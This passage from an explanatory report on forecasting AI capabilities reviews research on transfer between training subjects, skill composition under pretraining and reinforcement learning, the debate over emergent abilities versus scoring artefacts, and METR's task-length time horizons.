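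The objection seems right about measuring how much more capable one model is than another, but not about ranking them. A model with a higher ECI is probably better at most things, and researchers can check whether it also has abilities nobody expected. But there may be no fact about whether one generation's gain in general capability was twice as large as another's, so it would be hard to show that new abilities arrive out of proportion to such gains.

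### Training on one subject and testing on others

An experiment can distinguish the deep world from the contingent one because the researcher chooses what the model is trained on. If training on mathematics alone also improves a model's planning, which is called transfer, then the two skills share something.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues tested more than 20 published models with strong mathematics scores and found that most models' gains had not transferred to other subjects. Because these models differed in many ways, the team then ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model with 14 billion parameters, on the same mathematics problems, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for each correct answer. Supervised fine-tuning trained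 it to imitate example answers, in this case worked solutions from a larger model.

Reinforcement learning raised the average mathematics score from 27.7% to 53.8% and also raised the scores on all eight tests of other subjects. Imitation gave mixed results. The version of imitation that copied long chains of reasoning raised the score on graduate-level science from 42.6% to 55.9%, but lowered the scores on following instructions from 69.2% to 42.3% and on spotting false statements from 35.7% to 2.3%.

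In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) later used the same mathematics data to train the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma-3-12B with reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage scores before and after training in both studies.

| Test | Qwen (Huan and colleagues) | Qwen (Cheng and colleagues) | Gemma (Cheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 → 87.8 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
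| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 → 74.0 | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
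| Using tools (ToolUse) | not tested | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |

The most striking gain in the first study was 55 points in planning. But when Cheng and colleagues tested the same model before training, it scored 54.3% rather than the 10.7% found in the first study, and training then added only 12 points. The model could evidently plan much better than its first score suggested, and the way the first team ran the test had hidden most of that ability. The gains on questions about a passage look suspicious for a similar reason. A model that solves three quarters of the mathematics problems can presumably read a short text, so it probably scored 12% because it gave answers in the wrong form.

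Some of the losses may be equally misleading. The test of spotting false statements has yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. A model that scores 2.3% has probably stopped answering in the expected format rather than lost its ability to tell true from false.

Wang and Heckel (2026) measured how large such effects can be in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. Published versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had extra training in reasoning scored an average of 27 points higher in mathematics than the original. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to give every model, including the original, some practice on the benchmark. They started with one solved example, then used the test's own questions without the official answers and rewarded whichever answer the model gave most often. The gap almost disappeared,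 although models that had learned from a much stronger teacher model kept an advantage.

Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the reported improvement came from familiarity with the task. But the practice they gave the original model was itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so it may have taught that model some of the same reasoning. Either way, a rise of 10 or 20 points after training on another subject isn't enough to show that a model has gained an ability.

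### Why transfer helps some tasks and harms others

After the same training as Qwen, Gemma got slightly worse at science and planning, where Qwen had improved, and better at using tools, where Qwen had got worse. Gemma had already learned to follow instructions before the experiment, while Qwen was a base model, so the difference might come from the stage of training rather than the model's design. Either way, a developer who had seen only Qwen's results would have predicted several of Gemma's wrongly.

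Cheng and colleagues think that reinforcement learning mostly changes which strategies a model chooses. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training, and sorted them by method. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On a coding question that asked for the smallest difference between two numbers at least a certain distance apart in a list, the model tried three methods before training and used an efficient search every time afterward. In their mathematical model, training makes a strategy more likely if it works on many of the training problems. Performance on another task improves if the same strategy works there, and gets worse if the task needs a strategy that training has made rare.

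About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method absent from the 16 earlier answers to the same question. Training didn't necessarily create these methods, because a model that uses a method 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not using it in 16 answers.

Subjects also differ in how much training on other subjects helps. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compared six subjects and found that models improved readily at mathematics, coding and science after training on other subjects, but mostly needed direct training to improve at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that models reached about 97% on a logic test after training on logic, but mostly levelled off near 30% after training on other subjects.

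Both papers suggest that the subjects that gain little are those that appear less often in pretraining text. If so, much of the apparent transfer happens because training in one subject makes it easier for a model to use what it already knew about another. That can still surprise a developer, but it gives less reason to expect strong abilities in subjects the model has read very little about.

Transfer doesn't have to be equal in both directions, either. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training a base model on puzzles about who is lying and who is telling the truth raised its MATH500 score to 68.4%, close to the 69.0% of a version given general post-training. But training on a single set of puzzles often lowered coding scores. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved other skills better than imitation did, but improved them only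 slightly.

### From office work to software

Most of these experiments used short questions. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that work through long tasks. The researchers trained a 122-billion-parameter model on 363 office tasks, such as reviewing a company's software subscriptions and recommending which to cancel. Although none of the tasks involved programming, the model's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software projects, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

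The trained model seems to have picked up better working habits. It ran formal tests of its code in 73% of attempts, up from 38%, and added about a quarter as many lines as the original model. In one task, the original model removed some functions without looking for other code that used them, and left that code broken. The trained model searched for the affected code and fixed it. In an office task about a library catalogue, the trained model also checked that it had read all the history books, while the original model worked from a list of only 44.

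The argument for unforeseen abilities predicts this kind of gain, since checking one's work is useful in almost any job. But the gain was uneven across the 731 software tasks. The trained model solved 77 that the original had failed, and the net improvement was about 42, so it must have failed about 35 that the original had solved.

The source of the habits is also uncertain. Before reinforcement learning, the team trained the model to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, and it could have picked up the careful habits from those attempts instead of from office work. The team did only one training run and didn't compare it with an equal amount of software training. Its members work for Surge AI, which sells training data, and so have an interest in showing that such data is widely useful.

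### What the experiments rule out

Thomson's picture of many small, overlapping abilities fits these results better than a strictly deep or strictly contingent world. If the world were strictly deep, raising the single shared ability should not make a model worse at using tools or following instructions. Office tasks would have done nothing for software repair in a strictly contingent one. Thomson's picture explains why transfer is patchy, but explaining the losses requires an addition such as Cheng and colleagues' competing strategies.

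Leading developers train on many subjects at once, which may prevent some of the losses. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning* found that an even mixture of its six subjects improved reasoning in general, with little sign that the subjects interfered with one another. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to the mathematics data, Qwen's planning score rose further, from 66.1% to 72.1%. But its scores still fell on two skills the broader mixture left out, from 59.6% to 56.7% for following instructions and from 22.7% to 20.6% for using tools.

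## How known skills combine into untrained ones

A list of 1,000 skills contains about 41 billion different sets of four. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens of training text divide into 2.8 billion passages of 500 tokens each. If each passage required a different set of four skills, training would have covered only 7% of the possible sets. A model that can handle many more sets than that must be able to combine skills that never appeared together in its training text. Researchers call this ability composition.

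The 7% figure depends on how many skills each passage needs. A passage that needs eight skills contains 70 sets of four, so 2.8 billion such passages could in principle cover all 41 billion sets of four. But a list of 10,000 skills gives about 2.5 × 10^27 sets of eight, far more than any training text could contain. Even someone who knew every individual skill a model has could therefore not check every combination.

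### From lower loss to larger sets of skills

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) tried to work out how fast ability at sets of skills should grow as loss falls. They begin with a diagram called a skill graph, which has dots for skills on one side and dots for passages of text on the other. Lines connect each passage to the skills a reader needs to understand it. One of their passages is a sentence that the computer scientist Terry Winograd made famous: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To know who "they" are, a reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to, follow the word "because" and know that demonstrations sometimes turn violent, so at least three lines connect to this sentence. They assume that a list of skills exists, without having to write it out, and that each passage needs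 the same number of skills, drawn at random.

Arora and Goyal then test understanding with multiple-choice questions such as "Who feared violence?" A model that gives each of two answers a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, while a competent reader would have a loss of zero. All of the model's loss is therefore excess loss, meaning loss above the minimum that an ideal predictor would have. Arora and Goyal assume that a model's average loss on such questions stays close to its excess loss on ordinary text. They define a model's competence on a skill as its success rate on questions about passages that need that skill, and its competence on a set of skills as its success rate on questions about passages that need all of them.

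An average doesn't settle how well a model does on each skill. If it makes mistakes on 10% of passages, these might nearly all be passages that need the same few skills. Arora and Goyal prove that random mixing limits this. Let θ be the share of passages with a mistake and k the number of skills per passage. All but a fraction α of the skills then have mistakes on at most a share βθ of their passages, provided that

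kθ · D(αβ, α) > H(θ)

Here H(θ) = −θ log₂ θ − (1 − θ) log₂(1 − θ), which grows with the number of ways to choose the passages with mistakes. D(p, q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) measures how unlikely randomly drawn lines are to bunch up on one group of skills. When the inequality holds, bunching is so unlikely that no choice of passages with mistakes can produce it. For eight skills per passage and mistakes on 10% of passages, the inequality guarantees that at least 80% of skills have mistakes on no more than about 31% of their passages.

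Corollary 13 extends this guarantee to combinations of skills. Suppose a larger model has half the excess loss, so it makes mistakes on 5% of passages. If the passages are joined at random into pairs, at most 10% of these double passages contain a mistake. Each double passage needs 16 skills, which can be grouped at random into eight pairs. The inequality then has the same numbers as before, with pairs of skills in place of single skills, so for at least 80% of pairs, the model makes mistakes on no more than 31% of their double passages. More generally, dividing the excess loss by any whole number k gives sets of k skills the guarantee that single skills had before.

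Using Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, Arora and Goyal estimate that ten times the parameters and ten times the text roughly halve the excess loss. Each such step then doubles the size of the set:

| Parameters and training text | Excess loss | Size of set with the original guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1 | 1 |
| 10× | 1/2 | 2 |
| 100× | 1/4 | 4 |
| 1,000× | 1/8 | 8 |

The corrected constants make the growth slightly faster. For Chinchilla, a tenfold increase in both parameters and training tokens would lower the excess loss from 0.156 to 0.069, a factor of 2.3. In Arora and Goyal's example, a model trained on 10 billion tokens, about the scale of GPT-2, is good at single skills, and a successor trained on 10 trillion tokens is good at most combinations of eight skills.

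If the theory is right, skill at combinations grows gradually, and anyone can estimate its growth from the loss. But the guarantee covers most combinations without specifying which ones. A developer would know that at least 80% of pairs had reached a certain level, but not whether any particular pair had.

### Where the guarantee stops

In the proof, a model can be competent at a pair of skills without combining them. A double passage might consist of a recipe followed by a football report, with one skill of the pair coming from each. A model needs both skills to answer questions about the two halves, but it doesn't need to combine them. Much of what Corollary 13 guarantees is that a model will be reliable at two skills within the same stretch of text, which is a weaker ability than combining them.

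Real text doesn't mix skills at random. Legal reasoning appears with contracts but hardly ever with knitting patterns. An unforeseen ability would be most surprising in the combinations that people almost never write about, and a model could fail at all of them with no visible effect on its loss.

Arora and Goyal also state that the guarantee holds only for text like the training text. An error message from a program that an agent has just written may be very different from that text. The theory also doesn't predict how fast ability grows within a subject. Arora and Goyal divide text into clusters such as news, mathematics and code, and a fall in the overall loss could come mostly from one of them. So nobody can use the theory to predict when models will be able to combine sets of eight coding skills.

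The theory counts a wrong answer against every skill the passage needs, even if the model had trouble with only one, so the model's real competence may be higher than the theory guarantees.

Arora and Goyal tested the idea informally by asking a chatbot for a couple of lines that showed four skills: pronoun use, simple logic, simple physics and an understanding of sentiment. The chatbot described a man named John feeling tranquil at sunset, and explained that the setting sun was the physics and its effect on John was the logic. They noticed that chatbots did worse when the list contained harder or rarer skills. Arora and Goyal then worked with Yu and others to develop a proper test, Skill-Mix (2024), which was an early attempt to measure composition directly. It requires a model to write text that combines several named skills. As the sunset example shows, somebody scoring such a test has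 to judge whether a skill is really present in the text or the model has merely claimed that it is.

### The order in which combinations appear

In their study of small tasks during pretraining, Liu and colleagues could check this more strictly because each task had one right answer. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared no earlier than any of its parts. If the order were random, a task with two parts would come last only about a third of the time. The combined task appeared before one part in 19 cases and before both in three.

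All three of those combinations involve giving a first letter. The separate test of that skill used the first letter of a whole sentence, while the combinations used the first letter of a single word, so the combinations may simply have been easier than the separate test.

The similarity between models in the order that tasks appear also depends on how "appear" is defined. The correlation is 0.81 when a task counts as having appeared once the model gets 80% of the answers right. When Liu and colleagues instead set the threshold at half of each model's own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.53. The fixed threshold is more sensible because a weak model can reach half of a poor best score very early.

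To predict the learning curves of combinations, the team recorded the pattern of activity inside a model while it answered each task correctly. Tasks with similar patterns tended to have similar learning curves. The researchers therefore held back each of 26 combinations and estimated its curve from the curves of tasks with similar patterns. The average squared correlation (R²) between the predicted and actual curves ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across models, where 1 would be a perfect match in shape. For one model, R² was 0.99 for translating a French word into English and putting it in capitals, but 0.51 for English into French.

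This regularity counts against the idea that combined skills appear unpredictably. If larger tasks behaved the same way, a developer could watch the component skills appear during training and have some warning of the combined ones.

R² makes the predictions look better than they were, though, because a predicted curve can have the right shape but the wrong height. When the team used only the curves of simple tasks, R² for the 13-billion-parameter model hardly changed, from 0.84 to 0.86, but the average error in the predicted score rose from 10 to 24 percentage points. The simple tasks were enough to predict roughly when the model would improve, but the team needed the curves of other combinations to predict how well it would do.

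The method also needs correct answers from the model to extract a pattern, so it can't warn about a task that no available model can do. And the team left out combinations whose scores hardly changed during training. Most of these involved spelling a word backwards, on which the models usually kept scoring zero, so the test contains few cases in which composition failed.

Each task has only two or three steps, and the researchers built it from parts they had chosen. Breaking into a company's network can take dozens of steps, and nobody has a list of the parts in advance.

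### Practice at combining

Reinforcement learning might do more than pretraining to produce new combinations, because it rewards any attempt that works. Researchers disagree about whether it does. The pessimistic view is that it only makes a model more likely to do what it could already do.

Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, put this view into a formula. GRPO is a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same problem, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the original model solves a problem with probability p, the best possible result of such training is

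new p = ap / (1 − p + ap), where a = e^(1/β)

and β is the strength of the penalty. If p is zero, it stays zero. With β at 0.5, a is about 7.4, and a success rate of 1% can rise to about 7%.

However, the limit is much looser at the settings researchers often use. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) sets β at 0.05, which makes a about 485 million. Under the formula, a success rate of one in a million could then rise to 99.8%. The practical obstacle is getting a first success to reward, because 250,000 attempts at that initial rate have a 78% chance of all failing. The formula also treats each problem separately, but learning to solve an easy problem may make a model more likely to solve a harder one.

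Ni and colleagues' experiment was a strict test because they trained small models, with 45 million parameters, from scratch and knew everything the models had seen. The models learned two operations on strings of five characters. One replaced each character according to a fixed table, turning TSKE3 into 4EUOT. The other moved the first character to the end, turning 4EUOT into EUOT4. During pretraining, the models saw each operation applied twice in a row, but never one followed by the other. They then scored 0% on the combination, and reinforcement learning didn't help, even on the combined problems. When combined examples made up 2.5% of the pretraining data, or about 1.7 million of 67 million examples, the models scored 75%, and reinforcement learning raised that by as much as 10 points.

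Krishnamurthy and colleagues obtained a similar result with a published 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They taught it arithmetic in a system with only 11 numbers, all with scrambled names, so that it could not rely on ordinary arithmetic. It learned to carry out a series of operations and to work backwards to an unknown starting number. One of two versions also saw worked examples of two-part problems, in which the second part uses the answer to the first. Both versions then practised three- to five-part problems by reinforcement learning. The version that had seen two-part examples improved greatly, while the other didn't improve at all, although it had learned the separate skills.

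A model trained on short combinations of skills can learn to solve longer ones it hasn't seen. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training models on pairs of ordinary mathematics problems, in which the second needs the answer to the first, and then testing them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 69% of these chains, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%. Even without training on pairs, these models could link three problems much of the time, so the training strengthened an ability they already had.

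Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They taught a model single operations on strings, then trained it with reinforcement learning on nested ones, where the result of one operation becomes the input to another. They concluded that the model had acquired "genuinely new skills" by composing old ones, and that the ability to compose carried over to a different task for which the model already knew the individual skills. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe their own results as "in tension" with this.

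The two findings may be compatible. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' unprepared model began reinforcement learning with problems of at least three parts, and may have solved too few of them to learn anything. A model that begins with two operations is more likely to succeed by chance. Differences in pretraining may also matter. Published language models have been trained on a great deal of computer code, in which functions often use the results of other functions, whereas Ni and colleagues' small models had been trained only on the strings. Researchers therefore can't be sure that a published model's first successful combination in an experiment is the first combination it has encountered.

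*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* avoids that uncertainty by using a small artificial language in which the researchers knew all the pretraining data and could check every step. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer enabled the model to solve new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved, even with many more attempts. Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts helped at first, but the gains then levelled off. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than make common solutions slightly more common. But the model had learned its basic steps from examples that already chained steps together.

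### Why practising the parts is not enough

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between practising parts and practising combinations. It uses tasks on data structures, which are ways for a program to store information. A single operation might insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might then delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

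One copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained only on single operations, and another only on sequences of operations, for the same number of training steps. Training on single operations improved performance on those operations but helped little or not at all with sequences. Training on sequences greatly improved performance on sequences, and it helped with single operations about as much as training on them directly. The same pattern appeared in a small trial in which a model had to call several software tools to satisfy one request.

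Ni and colleagues' results suggest the same thing. Models that had practised two-step and three-step problems, but never one-step problems, at first scored 0% on one-step problems. Reinforcement learning on one-step problems then raised their score by about 6 points. For models that had practised only one and two steps, reinforcement learning did not improve scores on three-step problems.

He and colleagues explain the difference in terms of the situations that training covers. Every sequence begins with a single operation, so a model that gets sequences right must be good at first steps. But the middle of a sequence contains situations that practice on single operations may never show, such as a list that three earlier steps have changed. They prove that the failure rate on sequences is at most the error rate on single operations multiplied by a factor. The factor grows with the number of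 steps and with how rare the sequence's situations were in training. For a situation that never came up in training, good performance on the parts guarantees nothing. (Long tasks also give small errors more chances to ruin the result, which is a separate matter.)

Forecasters can use what they know about a model's training to judge how likely it is to combine skills in untrained ways. A model that has practised only separate skills is unlikely to combine them unexpectedly. Training agents on whole jobs, such as repairing a software project, gives them constant practice at combining skills and probably makes untrained combinations more likely. Outsiders can rarely make this judgment because they seldom know what was in the training data.

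### Skills that fit together

Some combinations remain hard even when a model is good at both skills. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning on pairs of mathematical skills, always in separate problems, and then tested the two together. For example, the model practised finding the largest whole number that divides two others, and finding the roots of a polynomial. The test asked for the greatest common divisor of these two polynomials:

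x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4)

The model received only the left-hand sides. Factoring them makes it plain that the answer is x² + 1. Training didn't improve the model's performance on this combination at all. For most other pairs, the combined score rose by about 6 points or less, even where the separate skills had improved greatly. On one kind of geometry problem, for example, the single-skill score rose from 13% to over 80%.

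The two best pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points. When Sun and colleagues replaced one skill in these pairs with a related one, most of the gain disappeared, and when they replaced both, the combined score often stayed flat or fell. They conclude that skills combine when they are conceptually close. That is plausible, but two pairs are weak evidence. The team also chose these pairs for their high scores, so some of the original gain was probably luck, and other pairs would have looked worse however close their skills were.

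The model may have failed to recognise how its skills applied to the polynomial problem. To solve it, the model has to notice that "common divisor" means the same thing for polynomials as for whole numbers, and that factoring is the way to find it. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) studied models that learned from examples in their instructions instead of further training, and concluded that the crucial part was recognising that a task combined several skills and matching each skill to the right step.

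How well a model combines skills also depends on the shape of the combination. In the number game Countdown, a player has to reach a target using given numbers and ordinary arithmetic. From 2, 3, 5 and 7, a player can make 10 as (2 + 3) × (7 − 5), which splits into two equal halves, or 8 as 2 + (3 × (7 − 5)), a chain in which each operation needs the result of the one inside it. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that reinforcement learning taught a model to handle more numbers than it had practised with, and shapes it had never seen. The model mastered shallow, balanced shapes before deep chains, and remained unreliable on chains that, like the second example, have most of their operations on the right. This may be because a model writes from left to right, so it has to write "2 + 3 ×" before the "7 − 5" that both operations depend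 on.

He et al. found a similar gradient. Repeating one operation was easiest, switching between insertion and deletion was harder, and tasks that split into branches and later merged the results were hardest. On the branching tasks, the model that had practised only single operations performed those operations almost perfectly, but its success rate on the full task fell to almost zero as the task grew longer. Two tasks made of equally easy parts can therefore differ greatly in difficulty, and a forecaster who lists only the parts will miss the difference.

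### When the task needs a new operation

The experimental results are most consistent for tasks that need something the model has never learned. Sun and colleagues trained their model to count the words that can be made from a few letters, such as five-letter words from three c's, two a's and two t's. The usual method is to go through the cases one by one. They then asked about words of length n when there are n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Going through the cases is impractical for large n, but the impossible words can be subtracted from the total. Three letters give 3ⁿ sequences of length n, and only the three that repeat a single letter throughout are impossible, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

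On problems where the familiar method no longer works, the trained model's score mostly stayed near zero. In the one group where it gained 10 points, its answers showed that it was still using the familiar method on problems simple enough to allow it. On problems about the rank of a matrix, training lowered the score from 70% to 40%, presumably because it made the model less likely to abandon the familiar method.

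A study by He and colleagues also tested their model on tasks that needed new skills, such as working in several dimensions or turning a story about clinic appointments into a formal problem. Training on combinations of skills helped only modestly with these tasks.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that a model can improve greatly without learning a new operation. They taught some models to solve the same arithmetic problems by two methods, working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Each method suits a different kind of problem, but the models initially chose between them at random. Reinforcement learning on longer problems taught them when to use each, and their accuracy rose from 47% to 96%. Models that had learned only one method finished at 51% and 58%, and never developed the other. Judged by accuracy alone, the improvement in the first group could be mistaken for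 the discovery of a new method.

These failures don't establish a fixed limit. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point to other work in which new reasoning abilities seem to emerge after much longer training on hard problems. They also cite *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a study of how models acquire new algorithms, as one of several that achieved lasting gains with a well-chosen mix of training problems. Developers can make a first success more likely, for example by starting with easier versions of a problem or rewarding partial solutions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' own training runs took two to three hours on a small model, so they are weak evidence about the leading models, which have had far more training and have settled mathematical conjectures that people could not.

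## Why a small improvement can look like a sudden new ability

When a task has many parts, one mistake can ruin the result. A model may therefore get steadily better at every part while its score on the whole task stays near zero, and then seem to learn the task all at once. Since 2022, researchers have argued over how many jumps in AI abilities happen this way and how many come from abrupt changes inside the models.

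### Thresholds and the marking of tests

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In a typical example, models across a wide range of sizes do no better than guessing, while larger ones do much better. On one set of arithmetic problems, the jump came at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and 68 billion for Google's LaMDA.

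Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word means the same thing in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had much the same design but 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance. GPT-3's flat scores were therefore of very little use in predicting what a larger model would do.

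Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. They argued that a score that gives partial credit shows "smooth, continuous, predictable changes in model performance" (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). Their paper asked whether emergent abilities were a "mirage", and their position became known by that name.

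Take sums with five-digit answers, and suppose a model has the same chance of getting each digit right, independently of the others. Under exact-match scoring, the model gets credit only if all five digits are correct:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average digits right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 of 5 | 0.001% |
| 30% | 1.5 of 5 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.5 of 5 | 3% |
| 70% | 3.5 of 5 | 17% |
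| 90% | 4.5 of 5 | 59% |

The middle column rises in equal steps, while most of the rise in the last column comes at the end. A small test makes the early progress even harder to see. At 30% per digit, a model would get every question wrong on a 100-question test about 78% of the time, so its improvement over pure guessing would usually not show.

GPT-3's three-digit addition looks less sudden when treated in the same way. If the answer has three independent digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. The first of these gains took roughly a doubling of model size and the second took a 13-fold increase, so accuracy per digit didn't speed up at the end. (This is only an inference from the published scores, and carrying makes real digits depend on one another.)

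Wei and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. They warned that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual improvement, and on six of their tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already falling among models that scored near chance. But they also pointed out that jumps occur on multiple-choice tests, where an answer can't be partly right.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed this up with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. The researchers measured the probability the model gave to the correct option instead of counting correct answers. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the true values, 100% for the correct option and 0% for the others. With four options, pure guessing gives a Brier score of 0.75, while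 giving 40% to the correct option and 20% to each of the others gives 0.48. Gradual improvement should therefore show up, but models stayed at the level of guessing on every measure until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value.

So smoother scoring doesn't remove every threshold. It is less clear what the models gained at this one. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) points out that MMLU requires both knowledge and the ability to answer in the required format, and attributes the jump to the latter. A model might know that Canberra is the capital of Australia and still be unable to answer with the corresponding letter, C. If this explanation is right, the models gained the ability to take the test, which is much less impressive than suddenly learning the 57 subjects it covers.

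### When every step has to succeed

The arithmetic example extends to any task with many steps, as in LeCun's argument about token errors. If a task has k independent steps and a model completes each with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability p^k. The model succeeds half the time when p^k = 0.5, which gives a task length of k = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Success per step | Success on 50 steps | Length completed half the time |
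|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | about 7 steps |
| 99% | 60% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 steps |

If errors are rare and independent, the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing without a mistake is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore multiplies that number by ten. Improving from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step has this effect, but it looks like a trivial gain on a saturated benchmark of single steps.

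By this formula, success on any long task rises from 10% to 90% as the error rate falls by a factor of about 22, however many steps the task has. Longer tasks become possible later, but the change isn't any sharper. Whether the change looks like a jump depends on how quickly the error rate is falling and how often somebody runs the test.

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) found a similar pattern in 19 published models. Scores on its multi-step problems were near zero for models trained with less than about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, and rose sharply above that. The researchers fitted a straight-line trend to the weaker models' accuracy at each step. The trend correctly predicted the five strongest models' accuracy at every step except the last.

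Real agents don't follow the formula exactly. If an agent with 90% reliability per step learns to catch and repair nine out of ten of its mistakes, its reliability per step rises to 99%, and its success rate on 50-step tasks rises from 0.5% to about 60%. So getting better at checking its work could make an agent able to complete many long tasks it used to fail, including some that nobody had in mind during training.

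Mistakes also cluster in particular tasks. Suppose a model makes no errors on nine-tenths of tasks and succeeds at 90% of steps on the rest. Its average success per step is 99%, the same as before, but it now completes 90% of 50-step tasks instead of 60%. It almost never completes the remaining tasks, and the average doesn't show which ones they are.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), an analysis of 10,664 runs by AI agents, found that success fell geometrically as tasks got longer, as the formula predicts. But the rate of decline depended almost as much on the structure of the task as on the model. Success fell fastest on a cipher task in which one early wrong edit spoiled everything that followed.

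### How long a task an agent can complete

METR, a research non-profit, measures an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

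The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the time horizon of an early version of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, GPT-5 at about three and a half hours, and Claude Opus 4.5 at a little over five hours. The best models' horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, about every 131 days since 2023, and about every 89 days since 2024. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. By that point METR's tasks were too easy for the best models, and METR called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

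In a further METR update on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The update includes tasks that take people much longer. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

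The differences between these figures look smaller when converted into reliability. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent might have a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success. On this assumption, the early GPT-4 gets through 82% of one-minute stretches, Claude Opus 4.5 gets through 99.8%, and a model with a horizon of 40 hours gets through 99.97%. The last two differ by only about 0.2 percentage points, but that is enough to extend the horizon from an afternoon's work to a week's.

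At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the success rate on a given task would rise from 10% to 90% in about 16 months. That is fast, but slow enough that anyone who keeps testing would notice the rise before it is complete.

Ord has since given up the idea of a constant failure rate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes his newer view that failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on", and shows that the data can't establish this either. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the steps in half of all tasks and 1% of the steps in the other half. On one-step tasks, it fails 5.5% of the time. Most of the 20-step tasks it completes are from the easier half, so if those tasks were one step longer, it would fail the added step only 2.2% of the time. The failure rate seems to decline, although it is constant within every task.

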